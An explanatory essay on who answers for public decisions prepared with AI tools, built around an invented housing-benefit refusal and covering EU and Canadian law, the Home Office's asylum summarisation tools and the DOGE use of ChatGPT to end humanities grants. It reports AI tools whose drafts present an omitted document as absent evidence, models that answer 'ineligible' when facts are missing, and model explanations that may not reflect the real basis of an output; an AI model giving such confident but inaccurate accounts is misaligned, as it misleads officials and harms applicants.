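# Human responsibility for public decisions prepared with AI: roles, review and records

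## How a public decision is made and where AI tools enter

Public authorities decide whether a person gets a benefit, a building permit or a school place. These are administrative decisions, meaning decisions by a public authority that affect the rights, duties or benefits of a person or organisation. The Council of Europe's *The Administration and You* (2024), a handbook on administrative law, gives planning permission, the allocation of public housing and passport applications as examples, and excludes court judgments and an authority's internal organisation. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which explains the federal rules on automation, also includes some steps that come well before any final outcome, such as opening an investigation into someone's conduct.

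Before any such decision, somebody has to collect the facts, find the rule, apply it and write down the reasons. This work is called decision preparation, and most AI tools in public offices do some part of it. *AI tools aimed at modernising planning unveiled* (Eichler, 2026) describes a tool being tested with Barnet, Camden and Dorset councils in England that sorts and summarises planning applications and gives the planning officer an initial assessment. *Cutting admin, not corners* (MHCLG, 2026), a post from the UK's housing and local government ministry, describes a prototype for homelessness services developed with nine councils. It drafts a housing plan from an assessment conversation, answers questions about the case file and finds similar cases.

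In both projects the ministry leaves the decision with a person. Housing officers review, edit and approve everything before they use it, and MHCLG's *Using AI to support planning decisions* (2026) describes the planning officer as "the key decision maker". Under the Canadian guide, these decisions would still count as partially automated, because that term applies whenever a system gives an officer a summary, score or recommendation while the officer is working on the case.

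People in this process have different roles, though one person sometimes fills all of them. The decision-maker is the official or body with legal power to make the decision. The preparer runs the tool or assembles its output for the decision-maker. The reviewer, who is often also the decision-maker, must check that output before anyone uses it.

### One case from application to appeal

Ms A, an invented applicant, lives alone in a two-bedroom flat and asks her city for a housing supplement, a monthly payment towards the rent. The city pays it to tenants on low incomes whose home is no larger than they need. For a single person that means one bedroom, unless they have a medical need for another room. Ms A needs her second bedroom for dialysis equipment. Her file contains 60 pages of bank statements, tenancy papers and correspondence, including a one-page letter from her hospital consultant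 about the equipment.

When her application arrives, the office registers it, checks that it is complete and puts it in a queue. A tool can do the sorting. The Canadian guide treats some of this work as clerical, such as checking that an applicant has filled in every mandatory field. The federal rules apply when a system sorts applications by how complex it estimates them to be, because it then assists or replaces somebody's judgment.

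Next, the caseworker establishes the facts by reading the file, asking for missing documents and perhaps interviewing the applicant. The right to be heard, one of the procedural principles in the Council of Europe handbook, gives the applicant a chance to put her side. Tools can transcribe the interview, extract figures from documents, match data from several registers and summarise the file. In Ms A's case, the caseworker uploads all 60 pages and gets back a summary of a page and a half, which has the correct rent, income and flat size but leaves out the consultant's letter.

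In *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) tested a similar use of AI with a large Canadian child welfare agency. They ran a language model, Llama 3.1, on caseworkers' notes to find those relevant to the goals in a family's service plan. The tools they tested could help to signal progress or a departure from the plan, but failed to detect the turns in a case that take social work training to recognise. Llama 3.1 was no longer new, and picking out notes is not quite the same task as summarising them, so the study doesn't give an error rate for Ms A's office, but it does point to the difficulty. Whether a page matters depends on the rule, and the caseworker asked for the summary before anyone had looked the rule up. A general request for a summary doesn't identify one hospital letter among the bank statements as important.

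Staff also use some AI tools at this stage without the authority's knowledge. For *Fault Lines*, Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 practitioners, policymakers and specialists in the UK between June and August 2025. Several described council staff secretly putting internal case notes into ChatGPT, and one reported well over a thousand users a month in council traffic to the site. The researchers found their interviewees largely through professional networks, so the interviews are evidence that the practice exists but do not measure how common it is. An official can therefore receive a summary from a colleague without knowing that a language model wrote it.

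Once the facts are assembled, somebody has to find the rule, which may be in a statute, a regulation, an internal manual or an earlier decision. Tools can search all of these. A common design is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program looks up the passages that fit the case and gives them to a language model with the question, so that the model works from the text of the law. The English planning prototype similarly retrieves relevant policies and precedents and flags constraints on a site. In Ms A's case, the tool retrieves the right rule, including its medical exception.

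The next step is assessment, where the rule is applied to the facts of the case. A tool can produce a score or category here, or propose an outcome. Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool, mandatory in aged care since November 2025, assigns each person to a funding class using data that human assessors collect. According to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*, assessors could not override the result, even when people whose health had worsened were given a lower level of support. A Senate inquiry heard that the department had received 834 requests for internal review. That figure doesn't show how many classifications were wrong, but it suggests how much can depend on a step that comes before the formal decision.

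The tool in Ms A's case proposes refusal because she lives alone and has two bedrooms, and the summary contains no medical need. A careful caseworker would notice the gap and ask her. Language models are bad at noticing such gaps, or at least those of late 2025 were. For *Learning When Not to Decide*, Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) worked with Colorado's labour department to write 250 questions about unemployment insurance, deliberately leaving legally required facts out of 56% of them. They gave four AI systems the same statutes and official guidance. The systems were right on 84 to 90% of the questions with complete facts. When facts were missing, they recognised that the case was still open only 15% of the time on average, and otherwise answered anyway. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, returned "ineligible" in 68% of the incomplete cases, although none contained a disqualifying fact.

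Telling the systems to hold back when information was missing had mixed results. GPT 5.2 rose from 30% to 90% on the incomplete cases but fell from 85% to 68% on the complete ones. A fixed procedure worked better: drawing up a checklist of the facts the law requires, comparing each item with the case, then reviewing the comparison in a separate step. With this procedure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 89% on both kinds of case, up from 8% on the incomplete ones. As Afane and colleagues acknowledge, these are test questions about one state's law with facts neatly removed, and real files are messier. Newer models may also do better. Still, the result is closely relevant to Ms A's case, because a checklist would have shown that her medical need was unresolved once the letter had dropped out of the summary.

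The tool then drafts a refusal letter to Ms A. The letter is written in good official style and cites the rule correctly, but it falsely states that her file contains no evidence of a medical need for a second bedroom. The file contains the consultant's letter, which the summary omitted two steps earlier, and the draft now presents that omission as a finding of fact.

An official with the power to grant or refuse the supplement takes a few minutes to read the summary and the draft, see that they agree, and sign. The two documents agree because the tool wrote one from the other, but both contradict page 41 of the file. Even an attentive official could not discover this from the summary and the draft alone. The official may also be prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a tool's output without enough checking.

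At the notice step, the authority sends the person a letter with the decision, the reasons for it and usually instructions on how to object. In many legal systems, the time limit for a challenge then starts to run. Tools can put the text into plainer language or translate it. Ms A's letter does not mention a tool.

If she objects, the case enters its last stage. The Council of Europe handbook distinguishes internal review by the authority, review by a body outside the courts, and appeal to a court. Authorities can use AI tools at this stage to sort objections or summarise the file again, and objectors can use them too. Boughey (2026) writes in *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that language models have drastically increased the workload of many courts, tribunals and complaints bodies, which makes a quick summary more tempting for the reviewing officer. If the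 officer starts from the old summary, they will miss the consultant's letter again.

### What can be checked in each kind of tool

"AI" refers to very different programs, and how to check one depends on how it works. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts them into five classes. For checking, three kinds are enough: fixed-rule programs, statistical scoring programs and language models.

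People write every rule of a fixed-rule program into its code, so a lawyer and a programmer can, and should, compare the code with the statute together. Drawing on earlier legal scholarship, Rystrøm and colleagues describe failures in benefits systems in Florida, Texas and California caused by incorrectly coded rules. But even careful readers can miss problems, because thousands of rules can interact in ways that nobody can fully follow, and a rule that looks neutral can disadvantage one group. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a rule that refuses a benefit after six months without work and so excludes women on maternity leave.

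Many older rule programs stopped when a required fact was missing. If Ms A's case had gone through a form with a box for medical need, an empty box would have held it up, unless someone had already ticked "no". But the builders of these programs had to translate the law by hand, provision by provision, and the programs broke when the law changed. Not all automated systems stop when information is missing, either. Afane and colleagues cite Michigan's unemployment system, whose designers made no provision for insufficient information and which falsely accused more than 20,000 residents of fraud.

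A statistical score comes from patterns in past cases. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool in Pennsylvania scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect, using a model whose weights an expert can read. Even experts can't follow the logic of more complex models, so they have to test how those models behave. With either kind of model, a reader can't tell from a score of 18 whether a particular family is dangerous. An authority can, however, check many past cases to see how often the feared outcome followed high and low scores, and whether the mistakes fall more heavily on one group. A good result in such a test supports using the score in general, but doesn't show that the score is right for an individual family.

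The way to check a language model's text is to compare it with its source. Testing over many cases also helps, and an authority has to do it on its own tasks. New York City launched its MyCity chatbot without enough of this testing, and the chatbot wrongly suggested to business owners that they could take a cut of their workers' tips. But an official can't tell from a low average error rate which of today's summaries leaves something out. Asking the tool why it proposed refusal won't reveal this either. Rystrøm and colleagues warn that a model's explanation may not reflect the basis of its output, however persuasive it sounds.

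The reviewer has to check the summary against the file and also the file against the summary. The first check catches invented facts. The reviewer looks for each sentence of the summary in the file, which is quick, especially if the tool gives page numbers. The second check catches omissions. The reviewer has to go through the file and decide whether each page should have been in the summary, which is close to doing the work that the tool was supposed to save. When MHCLG evaluated its housing prototype, it framed accuracy as whether the output is "grounded in the source material". This is a sensible test, but Ms A's summary would pass it because every sentence in it is true.

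Many products combine these kinds. A planning tool may apply a fixed threshold, rank applications and write a summary on the same screen, and each part needs its own check. Rystrøm and colleagues also distinguish agentic systems, which carry out a series of steps by themselves and which someone has to monitor while they run. Ms A's tool is not agentic, because the caseworker starts each step by hand.

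### Three questions about Ms A's refusal

The official had the legal power to decide and signed the decision, but a tool run by a caseworker supplied the facts, the proposed outcome and the wording of the reasons. The Council of Europe handbook treats a decision made through an algorithmic system as if public officials had made it, since nobody can hold a machine to account. This gives Ms A an authority to complain to, but it does not settle what the official's signature added to the outcome.

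It is unclear who should have noticed that the tool left out an important document. The caseworker had all 60 pages but may not have read them. The official could have opened the file but had no particular reason to. Whoever chose the tool may have tested it without checking how often it leaves out documents that matter.

Ms A knows that she sent the letter, so she can see that the refusal is wrong, but not why. The caseworker may have overlooked the letter, the official may have read it and thought it too weak, or it may never have made it into the summary. Each possibility calls for a different remedy, but a file that holds only her documents and the signed refusal would look the same in all three cases. To tell them apart later, someone would need the summary, the tool's log of its inputs and outputs, and a note in the file of what the official checked before signing.

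## The line between preparing a decision and making it

When people complain about its tool, Ms A's city answers that the tool only prepares the decision and an official makes it, so the safeguards for automated decisions aren't needed. Governments often argue this way, and the argument has some merit. Senior officials have always signed decisions based on a junior colleague's note, and nobody concludes that the junior colleague made the decision.

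The argument holds only if the tool does nothing but prepare the decision, a human actually makes it, and the law reserves its safeguards for decisions that machines make alone. The last condition is the easiest to check, because anyone can look up the law. It is roughly true in some places and false in others.

### Where the law draws the line

The best support for the argument is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The most important exception for public authorities applies where a law authorises the automation and protects the person's rights. If an official reads Ms A's papers, thinks about them and signs a refusal, then on a plain reading Article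 22 doesn't cover that refusal, because it wasn't based "solely" on automated processing.

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union made it easier for the output of one kind of tool to count as a decision. The case, C-634/21, concerned SCHUFA, a German agency that scores people's creditworthiness. A lender had refused someone a loan after getting negative information from SCHUFA, and the person wanted to know what the score was based on. SCHUFA explained in outline how it calculates scores but withheld the details as a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions, an argument very close to the one Ms A's city would make.

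The Court disagreed and held that producing the score automatically is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan almost every time. The Court reasoned that treating the score as mere preparation would leave people with a gap in their legal protection. SCHUFA would owe them no safeguards because it had decided nothing, and the bank couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

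This judgment may not help Ms A. The Court considered a score that predicts behaviour, and a summary of her file predicts nothing. The tool's proposal to refuse is closer to a score, since an official could draw on it just as strongly. But the Court was worried about a gap between two organisations, whereas a single authority runs Ms A's tool and signs the letter to her, so she can hold that authority to account. Still, her official can't explain why the summary lacks the consultant's letter any better than the bank could explain the score.

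Whether officials "draw strongly" on a tool depends on how they use it in practice, so the tool's manual is not enough to judge it. An authority would have to check how often its officials depart from the tool's proposals across many cases. A low rate would still be ambiguous, because officials ought to agree with a tool that is usually right. The UK has replaced the EU wording since leaving the EU, and the test in its law is now whether there was meaningful human involvement in the decision.

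The EU's AI Act works differently because it classifies a system before anyone uses it. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including judging whether people qualify for essential public benefits and helping authorities to examine asylum applications. Under Article 6(3), a system intended for a listed use is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not "materially influencing the outcome of decision making". A provider, meaning the company or authority that develops the system, can rely on this exception if it intends the system for a preparatory task. It must then document why the exception applies.

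Recital 53, in the Act's preamble, gives examples of preparatory work: indexing and searching files, processing text and speech, linking data and translating documents. It explains that the output of such work should have very little impact on the assessment that follows, so the exception does not cover every tool used before a decision. A tool that proposes to refuse Ms A's supplement runs before the decision, but it is plainly meant to influence the outcome. A tool that only summarises her file is harder to classify, because it processes text, like the examples in the recital, but her case shows how much a summary can affect the result.

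The exception does not apply to systems on the Annex III list that profile people. These are always high-risk, however early in the process the authority uses them. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, finances or likely behaviour, so scoring a claimant's risk of committing fraud would count.

Most of this has no practical effect yet. Under the 2026 amendments to the Act, the duties for high-risk systems listed in Annex III, including logging and human oversight, apply only from 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI in products already covered by their own EU safety rules, such as lifts, they apply from 2 August 2028.

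Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making has the widest scope. It applies to tools used at any point in the process, even where an officer makes the final decision, so a department can't avoid it by arguing that its tool only prepares decisions. A federal department that used Ms A's tool would come under the Directive because of the summary alone, but a Canadian city would not, because the Directive binds only federal institutions.

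Under the Directive, a department must first assess a system's possible impact on a scale from level I to level IV, and its duties grow with the level. At levels III and IV, a human must make the final decision. Canada therefore requires a human decision-maker as one of the safeguards for the riskiest systems, even though a human's presence is supposed to make safeguards unnecessary.

These laws put the line in different places partly because they apply different tests. Article 22 depends on how a particular decision was made, the AI Act's exception on what the provider intends the system to do, and Canada's Directive on whether the system has any part in an official's judgment. The same summarising tool could fall outside Article 22 in an office where officials read the file and come close to falling under it in an office where they don't. An authority that has established that its tool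 isn't "solely automated" has therefore settled only the Article 22 question. It also remains bound by ordinary administrative law, which generally requires officials to consider the relevant evidence and limits their freedom to delegate the decision.

### The Home Office's asylum tools

The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, uses two language-model tools that seem to be well on the preparing side, since neither gives a score or recommends an outcome. Asylum Case Summarisation (ACS) condenses the transcript of an applicant's interview, which can run to 50 pages or more. Asylum Policy Search (APS) is a chat tool that finds and summarises the department's notes on conditions in applicants' home countries. Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation that wants the department to suspend both tools, reports in its investigation *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* that they run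 on OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024. All asylum decision-makers have had APS since July 2025 and ACS since April 2026.

The Home Office says the AI tools help with asylum casework and cannot decide a claim. Its research note on the pilots, *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), goes further and states that the tools cannot replace any part of the decision-making process. In *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament, Norris (2026), the minister then responsible, adds that decision-makers must read all the evidence specific to the claimant before they decide.

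The pilot of ACS ran in two eight-week phases in 2024. In the first, 60 decision-makers used the tool and 15 worked without it. In the second, 45 used it and 15 did not. They all worked in two units, which the department chose because they were available, and they logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without. The department tested APS in two other units from October to December 2024, where 50 users logged 270 cases and a comparison group of 30 logged 214.

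ACS users went through the transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, a saving of 32%, which implies that the task takes about 72 minutes without a summary. APS users saved 37 minutes per case on country research. Participants recorded these times themselves.

Technical specialists checked each summary before any decision-maker saw it. They judged 9% of the summaries to be inaccurate or missing information and removed them from the pilot, and those cases went ahead in the usual way. In a survey of users who worked with the remaining summaries, 23% of the 26 respondents, or about six people, were not fully confident in them. The sample is small, but the result deserves attention because these summaries had already passed a check.

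The Home Office found no sign that ACS made decisions better or worse. Decisions sampled from both groups did about equally well in the department's ordinary quality assessment, and none of the 11 users it interviewed felt that the summaries had influenced their decisions. But specialists had screened every summary before officials in the pilot used it. The results therefore can't show what happens when an official receives one of the bad 9%, which is when a summary would be most likely to damage a decision. Interviews are also a poor way to detect over-reliance, since an official who missed a fact because the summary omitted it would have no reason to mention it.

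Figures are also available for live use, though they need careful reading. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) attributes them to the department's replies to a freedom of information request about quality assurance after the rollout. Of the 203 summaries that specialists in the department checked, 139 passed, 45 (22%) failed and 19 are unaccounted for. A second review covered 56 summaries that had failed or been flagged, and 30 of them failed.

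Neither Illingworth's account nor Open Rights Group's makes clear how the specialists chose the 203. Open Rights Group calls the exercise dip sampling, which means checking a selection of cases, chosen at random or otherwise. If the sample was random, the failure rate across all summaries is probably between 17% and 28%. If the specialists picked cases that looked odd, or took them all from a few teams, the 22% applies only to those cases.

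Error rates may be higher now than in the pilot, as Open Rights Group concludes from comparing this figure with the pilot's 9%, but the two figures measure different things. In the pilot, specialists removed summaries that were inaccurate or incomplete. In live use, according to the department's explanation as reported by Illingworth, a summary fails if the specialists find it useless for getting oriented in the case or give it 2 or less for consistency. They also score its relevance, which includes whether it leaves out the most important facts from the interview, but a summary can't fail because of a low relevance score.

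Some of the 45 may therefore have failed because they were unhelpful, even though they contained nothing false. More worryingly, some of the 139 that passed may omit an important fact. Under these rules, a specialist could score a summary like Ms A's poorly for relevance and still have to pass it, unless the omission also made it useless as an introduction to the case.

Open Rights Group also estimates that specialists checked 0.3% of summaries between April and July 2026. The department hasn't disclosed how many summaries ACS produced in that period. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* explains that the percentage is based on an estimate of 70,000 cases. Illingworth gets about the same total by multiplying an average of 17,515 cases a month by four. If many of those cases never had an ACS summary, the true share is higher.

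Although 203 summaries are a small share of the total, a random sample of that size would be reasonably informative about how often the tool fails, whether the total was 10,000 or 70,000. The small share matters more for applicants whose summaries weren't sampled. Only the decision-maker is in a position to catch an error in their cases, because applicants aren't shown the summary or told about the tool, and whether the decision-maker catches it depends on what they read.

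Officially, the decision-maker reads everything. Norris also told Parliament that regular quality checks include whether officials have considered all the documents supporting a claim. *AI in Asylum Decisions* is a briefing by a campaigner at Open Rights Group and a co-author from SOAS University of London. In it, Alsherif and Deen (2026) object that caseworkers don't have to verify the tools' output against the original material. Both accounts can be true, because an official may be required to read the transcript without being required to compare it with the summary. If the official reads the whole transcript carefully, an omission in the summary should do little harm.

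The 23-minute saving makes it harder to be sure that this happens. Illingworth slightly overstates the problem in arguing that the saving exists only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript. Users in the pilot described the summary as a refresher, and someone who returns to a case after a few weeks, already knowing what it is about, can read the same pages faster. But the department measured the saving in time spent reviewing transcripts, so officials must have read either less or more quickly. The average doesn't show which, and the difference matters a great deal for the claim that a human decides on the evidence.

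Checking a doubtful sentence was also slow, because the pilot summaries didn't show where in the transcript the information came from. The designers left references out to keep the tool simple, but some users said the extra checking took up most of the time they would have saved. This was an odd choice, because the tool's safety depends on people going back to the transcript.

In March 2026, before ACS went to all caseworkers, barristers put the case against the department in a legal opinion, Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026). A refugee is someone with a well-founded fear of persecution, and the official has to consider all the material facts to decide whether an applicant has one. Some of these facts come from the applicant's interview and others from conditions in the country they fled. There is now a tool between the official and each of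 these sources. The barristers mainly argue that both tools create new text, whereas an index would only help the official find existing text, and that the tools may filter out crucial information. Johari (2026) similarly argues that ACS reconstructs the applicant's account rather than retrieving it.

The opinion is advice to a client that opposes the tools, based on public information, and a court might not accept its legal conclusions. But its description of what ACS does is hard to dispute. A short summary of 50 pages has to leave out most of what they contain, and an asylum claim can depend on a date, the name of a prison or a discrepancy between two answers. The department is right that ACS proposes no outcome, but the argument that ACS only prepares the decision also requires the evidence to reach the official unaltered, which doesn't follow.

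The officials in the department's comparison group read the transcripts themselves rather than colleagues' notes, so the tool adds a language model's selection of the evidence where there was none before. A colleague's note would filter the evidence too, and it would be useful to know how often such notes leave out something important.

APS is closer to an ordinary search engine. The Home Office designed it so that officials still have to open the full country note. In the pilot, users found that it gave enough information and references for 82% of their queries. An official can follow a reference and check within minutes whether the answer matches the note, but can't easily spot a relevant passage that the search failed to find. According to Electronic Immigration Network, a minister confirmed in August 2026 that testing of APS had stopped, so the department seems to be paying less attention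 to it than to ACS.

Neither the EU's AI Act nor Canada's Directive binds the Home Office, but applying them to its tools shows how much the result depends on the test used. ACS would clearly fall under the Canadian Directive. In the EU, a provider could try to take both tools out of the high-risk class by claiming that they are preparatory. The claim would be reasonable for APS, since searching is one of the examples in the recital. For ACS, it looks weak under the same recital, because a summary of the applicant's own testimony can easily have more than a very small impact on the assessment. A rule about solely automated decisions would not cover ACS as long as officials really read the transcripts.

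Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) reports that the department has committed to publishing updated evaluations, and that the independent borders inspector has asked Open Rights Group for more information while planning next year's inspections. Any evidence from the evaluations or inspections would be most useful if it showed how often officials open the transcript after reading the summary, and what they find there that the summary left out.

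### A ranked queue, a risk flag and a finished draft

Other common tools, such as ranked queues, raise the same problem in different forms. A ranked queue looks harmless because it settles only the order of cases. The Home Office has one called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases, which UA.News' *ORG says AI is being secretly used by the UK Home Office* mentions in its account of a Guardian report. The ranking is preparation if staff reach every case within a reasonable time and examine each with the same care.

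Ranking cases stops being preparation when officials never reach the bottom of the queue. Suppose a city has 1,000 urgent requests for housing help and enough staff to look at 300 before the winter. The ranking has then, in effect, denied 700 people help for the winter without any official looking at their files. The same program would be much less decisive in a city with more staff. A maximum waiting time would move it back towards preparation, and so would a rule that officials review some lower-ranked cases at random. Those reviews would also show whether the ranking was missing urgent cases.

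A risk flag marks a case for extra scrutiny, for example because a claim resembles earlier fraudulent ones. If the flag leads an official to check the bank statements and decide based on what they show, the tool has only directed the official's attention. The tool has a considerably larger role if the flag automatically stops a payment, or if officials start to treat the flag as evidence that the claimant must disprove. In Canada, the Directive can apply even to a tool that only directs attention. Under the AI Act, the exception for preparatory tasks would not cover a flag that relies on profiling benefit claimants.

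Authorities tend to concentrate on the people whom a tool flags, but the unflagged cases matter too. In some offices, these go straight to approval, so humans are involved only in the flagged cases. The rest are fully automated decisions, though mostly welcome ones. To say that a human decides every case, the authority would need officials to examine the unflagged cases too. Alternatively, it could admit that it automates approvals and apply the safeguards for automated decisions. Automating approvals may be sensible for a simple benefit with clear rules.

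A tool comes closest to making the decision when it writes a finished draft. The draft contains the facts, the outcome and the reasons, so the official only has to disagree if necessary. The official in Ms A's case was legally able to disagree, but the summary contained no reason to. If drafts were sent automatically unless somebody objected within two days, the tool would decide every case that nobody read in that time.

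Changing the order of work would do most to bring a draft back towards preparation. The official reads the evidence, records the main findings and chooses the outcome before the tool writes the letter. The model then contributes mostly wording, though someone still has to check that the letter matches the findings. Software can support this order, as eCAT does in US disability claims by taking examiners through the questions they have to answer. In Ms A's office, the official would have had to record whether Ms A had a medical need for the second bedroom, and which page of the file contained the evidence, before there was a refusal letter to sign.

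## What it means for an official to remain responsible

Authorities that use AI tools usually say that a human remains responsible for the decision. In Ms A's case, that human is the official who signed her refusal after reading a summary that left out the consultant's letter. "Responsible" has at least four meanings here, and the city's claim can be true in one sense but false in the others.

### Four meanings of "responsible"

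The city's position is sound if by responsibility it means legal authority. The official has the power to decide, so the signature turns a draft into an act of the city. This is why the refusal takes effect, why the time limit for objecting starts to run, and why Ms A complains about the city rather than the software company. Legal authority doesn't depend on how carefully the official read the file. If a caseworker without the power to decide had signed, the refusal would have been defective even if everything in it had been true.

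Answerability is the duty to explain and justify a decision to someone who can question it and impose consequences. For Ms A's refusal, that someone could be a review officer, a court, the elected council or an ombudsman (an independent official who investigates complaints about authorities). The official can explain how they read the rule, but a full account of the missing letter also needs input from the caseworker who ran the tool and whoever tested it, and the city may send only one of these people to the hearing.

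Liability determines who has to pay for or repair the damage, and discipline is the action an employer takes against its staff. In many legal systems, the authority compensates people for its officials' mistakes and can recover the money from an official only if the official was seriously at fault. If Ms A's objection succeeds, the city will owe her the months of supplement she missed. It may also discipline the caseworker, for example if the office's rules required staff to compare every summary with the file.

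Moral blame is the judgement that somebody acted wrongly and deserves reproach for it. A person can be blamed without having any legal role in the decision. Suppose testers told a manager that the tool often dropped one-page documents, and the manager launched it anyway to meet a deadline. The manager would deserve more blame than the official who signed, even though the manager's name appears nowhere in Ms A's file.

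Confusing these meanings causes problems. An authority may promise that the official remains responsible, meaning only that the decision is legally valid, and then blame the same official when something goes wrong. Or it may conclude that because nobody in the office was to blame, there is nothing to put right. Ms A should get her supplement whether or not the city finds anyone at fault.

### When it is fair to blame the official who signed

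Philosophers since Aristotle have accepted ignorance and compulsion as excuses. When an official signs a decision that others prepared, it is therefore fair to blame them for an error if they could have known of it, had the power to act on it and had the time to do so.

The first condition has to be "could have known" rather than "did know", because otherwise an official could avoid responsibility by never opening a file. The official in Ms A's case could have read page 41. Whether it was reasonable to expect this depends on what the official had reason to suspect. If the office had warned staff that the summaries leave things out, not looking was careless. If managers had presented the summaries as complete, the official relied on them much as they would on a trusted colleague's note. In either case, an alert official should have paused at the draft's claim that the file contained no evidence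 of a medical need, because a summary can't show that something is absent from the file.

An official can have a power on paper that is hard to use in practice. Ms A's official was free to refuse to sign, but that freedom would have been harder to use if the office had required a written justification for departing from the tool's proposal and none for following it. The Australian aged-care assessors could not override their tool's classifications at all. It would be unfair to blame an assessor for a wrong classification, even if they clearly saw that it was wrong, although they could still be at fault for not reporting it.

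Simple arithmetic shows whether the time condition is met. Suppose Ms A's official has to decide 40 cases in a working day of seven and a half hours, which leaves about 11 minutes for each. Reading a 60-page file at a minute a page takes an hour, so an official who read every such file in full would finish seven cases a day. Whoever set the target of 40 has in effect decided that officials won't read the files, whatever the manual requires, and bears much of the blame for what they miss.

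It is fair to criticize an official who knew about the 11 minutes and signed anyway, especially a senior one who could have complained or refused. But that official's fault is going along with a bad arrangement, which is different from overlooking a letter. The criticism has much less force against a junior official whose managers had ignored two complaints about the workload.

The three conditions apply to blame and, for the most part, to discipline, but they don't limit answerability. An official who could not have known of the error still has to tell the review officer what they did and didn't read before signing.

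### The argument from the signature

Behind the claim that the signing official is responsible, there is usually an argument that nobody spells out:

1. The official had the power to decide Ms A's case and signed the refusal.
2. Anyone who signs a decision with that power adopts everything in it, including what a tool or a colleague prepared.
3. Anyone who adopts a decision is responsible for the errors in it.
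4. The official is therefore responsible for the false statement about Ms A's medical need.

The first premise is true in Ms A's case. The second is a sensible legal rule, because without it every applicant would have to find out who wrote each sentence, and officials could disown any part that proved embarrassing.

The third premise is true if "responsible" means that the decision binds the city and the official has to account for it, and the conclusion then follows. The premise is false as stated if "responsible" means that the official deserves blame, because adopting an error is blameworthy only when the three conditions hold. The argument is persuasive because people accept the premise in the legal sense and then read the conclusion in the moral sense.

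Where an office has made checking possible, it is reasonable to treat a signature as an official's promise that they have checked the decision, and to blame them if they haven't. It is also reasonable to expect officials to read more carefully if they know they will be held responsible for errors. But if a case takes an hour to read and an official has 11 minutes, fear of blame won't make a proper check possible. Fear can also push officials towards accepting the AI tool's proposal, because an official who departs from it and turns out to be wrong has to defend a personal choice, while one who followed it can cite the proposal.

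In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how people can be blamed for the failures of automated systems they barely control. She compares the human operator to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame for a failure, which protects the reputation of the technical system. In one of her cases, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only whether the signal to close it had been sent. The operators took the light to mean that the valve was shut, and much of the early blame fell on them.

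Ms A's official made a similar mistake, taking a summary of what the tool had selected from the file to show what the file contained. The comparison is limited because the operators at Three Mile Island faced an emergency with confusing alarms, whereas an official at a desk can normally stop and open a document. A benefits office creates a moral crumple zone only to the extent that it denies officials that opportunity. Elish describes a pattern in how people assign blame, which doesn't prove that any given official was innocent.

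Blaming the signer also overlooks the other people who contributed. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson argued that so many officials contribute to what a government does that it is hard to say who is responsible for the outcome, which he called the problem of many hands. In Ms A's city, the caseworker may have expected the official to check the draft, while the official expected the caseworker to have read the file. The team that bought the tool relied on both of them to catch its errors, and the supplier told customers in its terms to verify the output. Each assumption is fairly reasonable on its own, but nobody read page 41.

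One objection to sharing responsibility is that if everybody is a little responsible, nobody will answer for the decision. Ms A would get a letter regretting a system error, and no one at the city would have to find out how it happened. An organisation can pay compensation, but it takes a person to attend a hearing, answer questions and promise to change a procedure. Thompson wanted to judge each official by what they had contributed and whether ignorance or compulsion excused them. He rejected both the idea that the person at the top should take all the responsibility and the idea that it belongs only to the organisation as a whole.

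This reply is right about answerability but much weaker on blame. A city can name the person who must explain a decision without presuming that person did anything wrong, and it can choose someone who is able to explain it. For the missing letter, that would be whoever answers for the tool as a whole rather than the official who signed.

### The humanities grants that DOGE ended

In May 2026, a federal court in New York addressed several of these questions in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a US agency that funds research, books, museums and archives. In April 2025, termination letters for more than 1,400 of its grants, worth over $100 million, went out under the name of its acting chair, Michael McDonald. In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, Judge McMahon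 (2026) found that McDonald had not made the decision to terminate the grants.

By law, the chair of the National Endowment for the Humanities decides on grants after hearing from a council of 26 private citizens. Chairs had accepted the council's recommendations more than 90% of the time because they trusted the expert review behind them. Nobody in the case thought this made the council the real decision-maker. An official can approve nearly every recommendation and still be the one deciding, if they know how the recommendations were made and can reject one.

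The terminations followed a different process. Early in 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding work connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and NEH staff rated the agency's grants for such connections. Then Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting body, took over. Neither had any experience of government or of awarding grants. Fox took the grants that NEH staff had marked as unconnected with DEI, submitted the short description of each one to ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He requested a factual answer of under 120 characters, beginning with yes or no and followed by a brief explanation. He did not define DEI and, as the government admitted, was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

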